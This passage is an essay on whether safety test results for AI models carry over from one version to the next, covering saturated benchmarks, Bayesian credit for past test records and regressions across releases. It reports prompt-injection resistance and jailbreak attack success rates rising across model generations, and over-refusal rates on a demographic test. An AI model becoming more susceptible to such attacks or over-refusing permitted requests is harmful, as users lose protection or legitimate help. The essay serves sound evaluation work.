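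Developers tend to drop a frozen test set once their models score almost perfectly on it. OpenAI says its standard test of harmful requests no longer gives a useful signal of incremental change. That is a good reason to build a harder test for measuring progress, but a nearly perfect score makes a regression easier to see. GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8% of the attacks in OpenAI's test of prompt injection through connected services, and GPT-5.5 then resisted only 96.3%. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired that test because recent models had saturated it. It would have been worth keeping to detect regressions, since rerunning an old test takes little effort.

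### How much evidence carries over

Engineers usually tie a reliability claim to one configuration. Zhao wants each claim to state which changes require a new assessment. These should include changes in the grader and in the mix of users, because either can alter the measured rate even when the model is unchanged.

Zhao suggests fuller test campaigns after significant changes and light monitoring in between, rather than a full set of tests for every release. But it is hard to know which changes are significant. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. One of the lessons it drew was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

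Statisticians can give a new version partial credit for the old one's record. Zhao points to several methods, including work by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) on replacing a system with one that people think is better. A simplified calculation shows the principle. Suppose the old version passed 300,000 tests without a failure, which supports a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100,000. An assessor is 90% sure that the update left this rate unchanged, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it raised the rate to 1 in 1,000. Before any new tests, the expected failure rate is

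0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

A 10% chance of a regression therefore makes the expected failure rate 11 times the old one. If the new version then passes 3,000 tests without a failure, that chance falls. A model that fails once in 1,000 would pass them all only 5% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a regression drops from 10% to about 0.6%. The expected failure rate falls to about 0.000016, or 1.6 times the old rate. The developer has recovered most of the old assurance with a hundredth of the tests.

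The calculation works because it considers only a large regression. If the update had raised the rate to 1 in 30,000, the new version would still pass all 3,000 tests about 90% of the time, so passing would be little evidence against a regression of that size. The assessor also needs a reason for being 90% sure that the update caused no regression. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a developer's track record would justify that figure after eight consecutive updates without a regression, if the ninth was the same kind of update.

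There is some evidence that safety results for one version of a model carry over to the next. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that refusal behavior differs less between generations of one model family than between families. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, over-refusal on a test about demographic groups rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and the rate of harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. The paper suggests that one version may represent its family's safety behavior reasonably well.

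In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) found larger changes when they gave two generations of four model families 726 harmful prompts written by professional testers. The attack success rate rose from below 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to about 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 4–7% for GPT-4o to about 27% for GPT-5. The size of these increases is doubtful, because the paper's own summary gives much smaller ones and the group of human raters changed between the two rounds. But Claude had the lowest rates and Mistral's Pixtral the highest in both generations. A family's rank may therefore carry over to a new generation better than its failure rate does, but a verdict depends on the failure rate.

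### Maintained or solved

A behavior that each release could break keeps needing attention, so it doesn't seem to qualify as solved. Suppose every update has a 95% chance of keeping a behavior within its limit. With five updates a year, the chance that all five do so is about 77%. The developer therefore has to keep testing after a good result, and customers can't rely on last year's verdict. On this view, "solved" should apply at most to a version that no longer changes.

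The objection is that many solved problems need upkeep. Cities still test their drinking water every day, but hardly anyone would deny that they have solved waterborne cholera. The tests are routine and rarely find a problem, and the staff know what to do if one appears. By this standard, a safety behavior could count as solved even though every release needs a check, as long as the developer's usual methods keep producing versions that pass. The claim would then be about the developer's process, and the evidence for it would be a series of releases rather than a single test.

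That evidence is thin so far. OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 each include at least one regression that the company acknowledged or was still investigating. But GPT-6 Astra scored on par with or above GPT-5.6 Sol in all of OpenAI's tests with challenging harmful requests. After one clean release, the same track-record rule gives a probability of two thirds that the next will also be clean.
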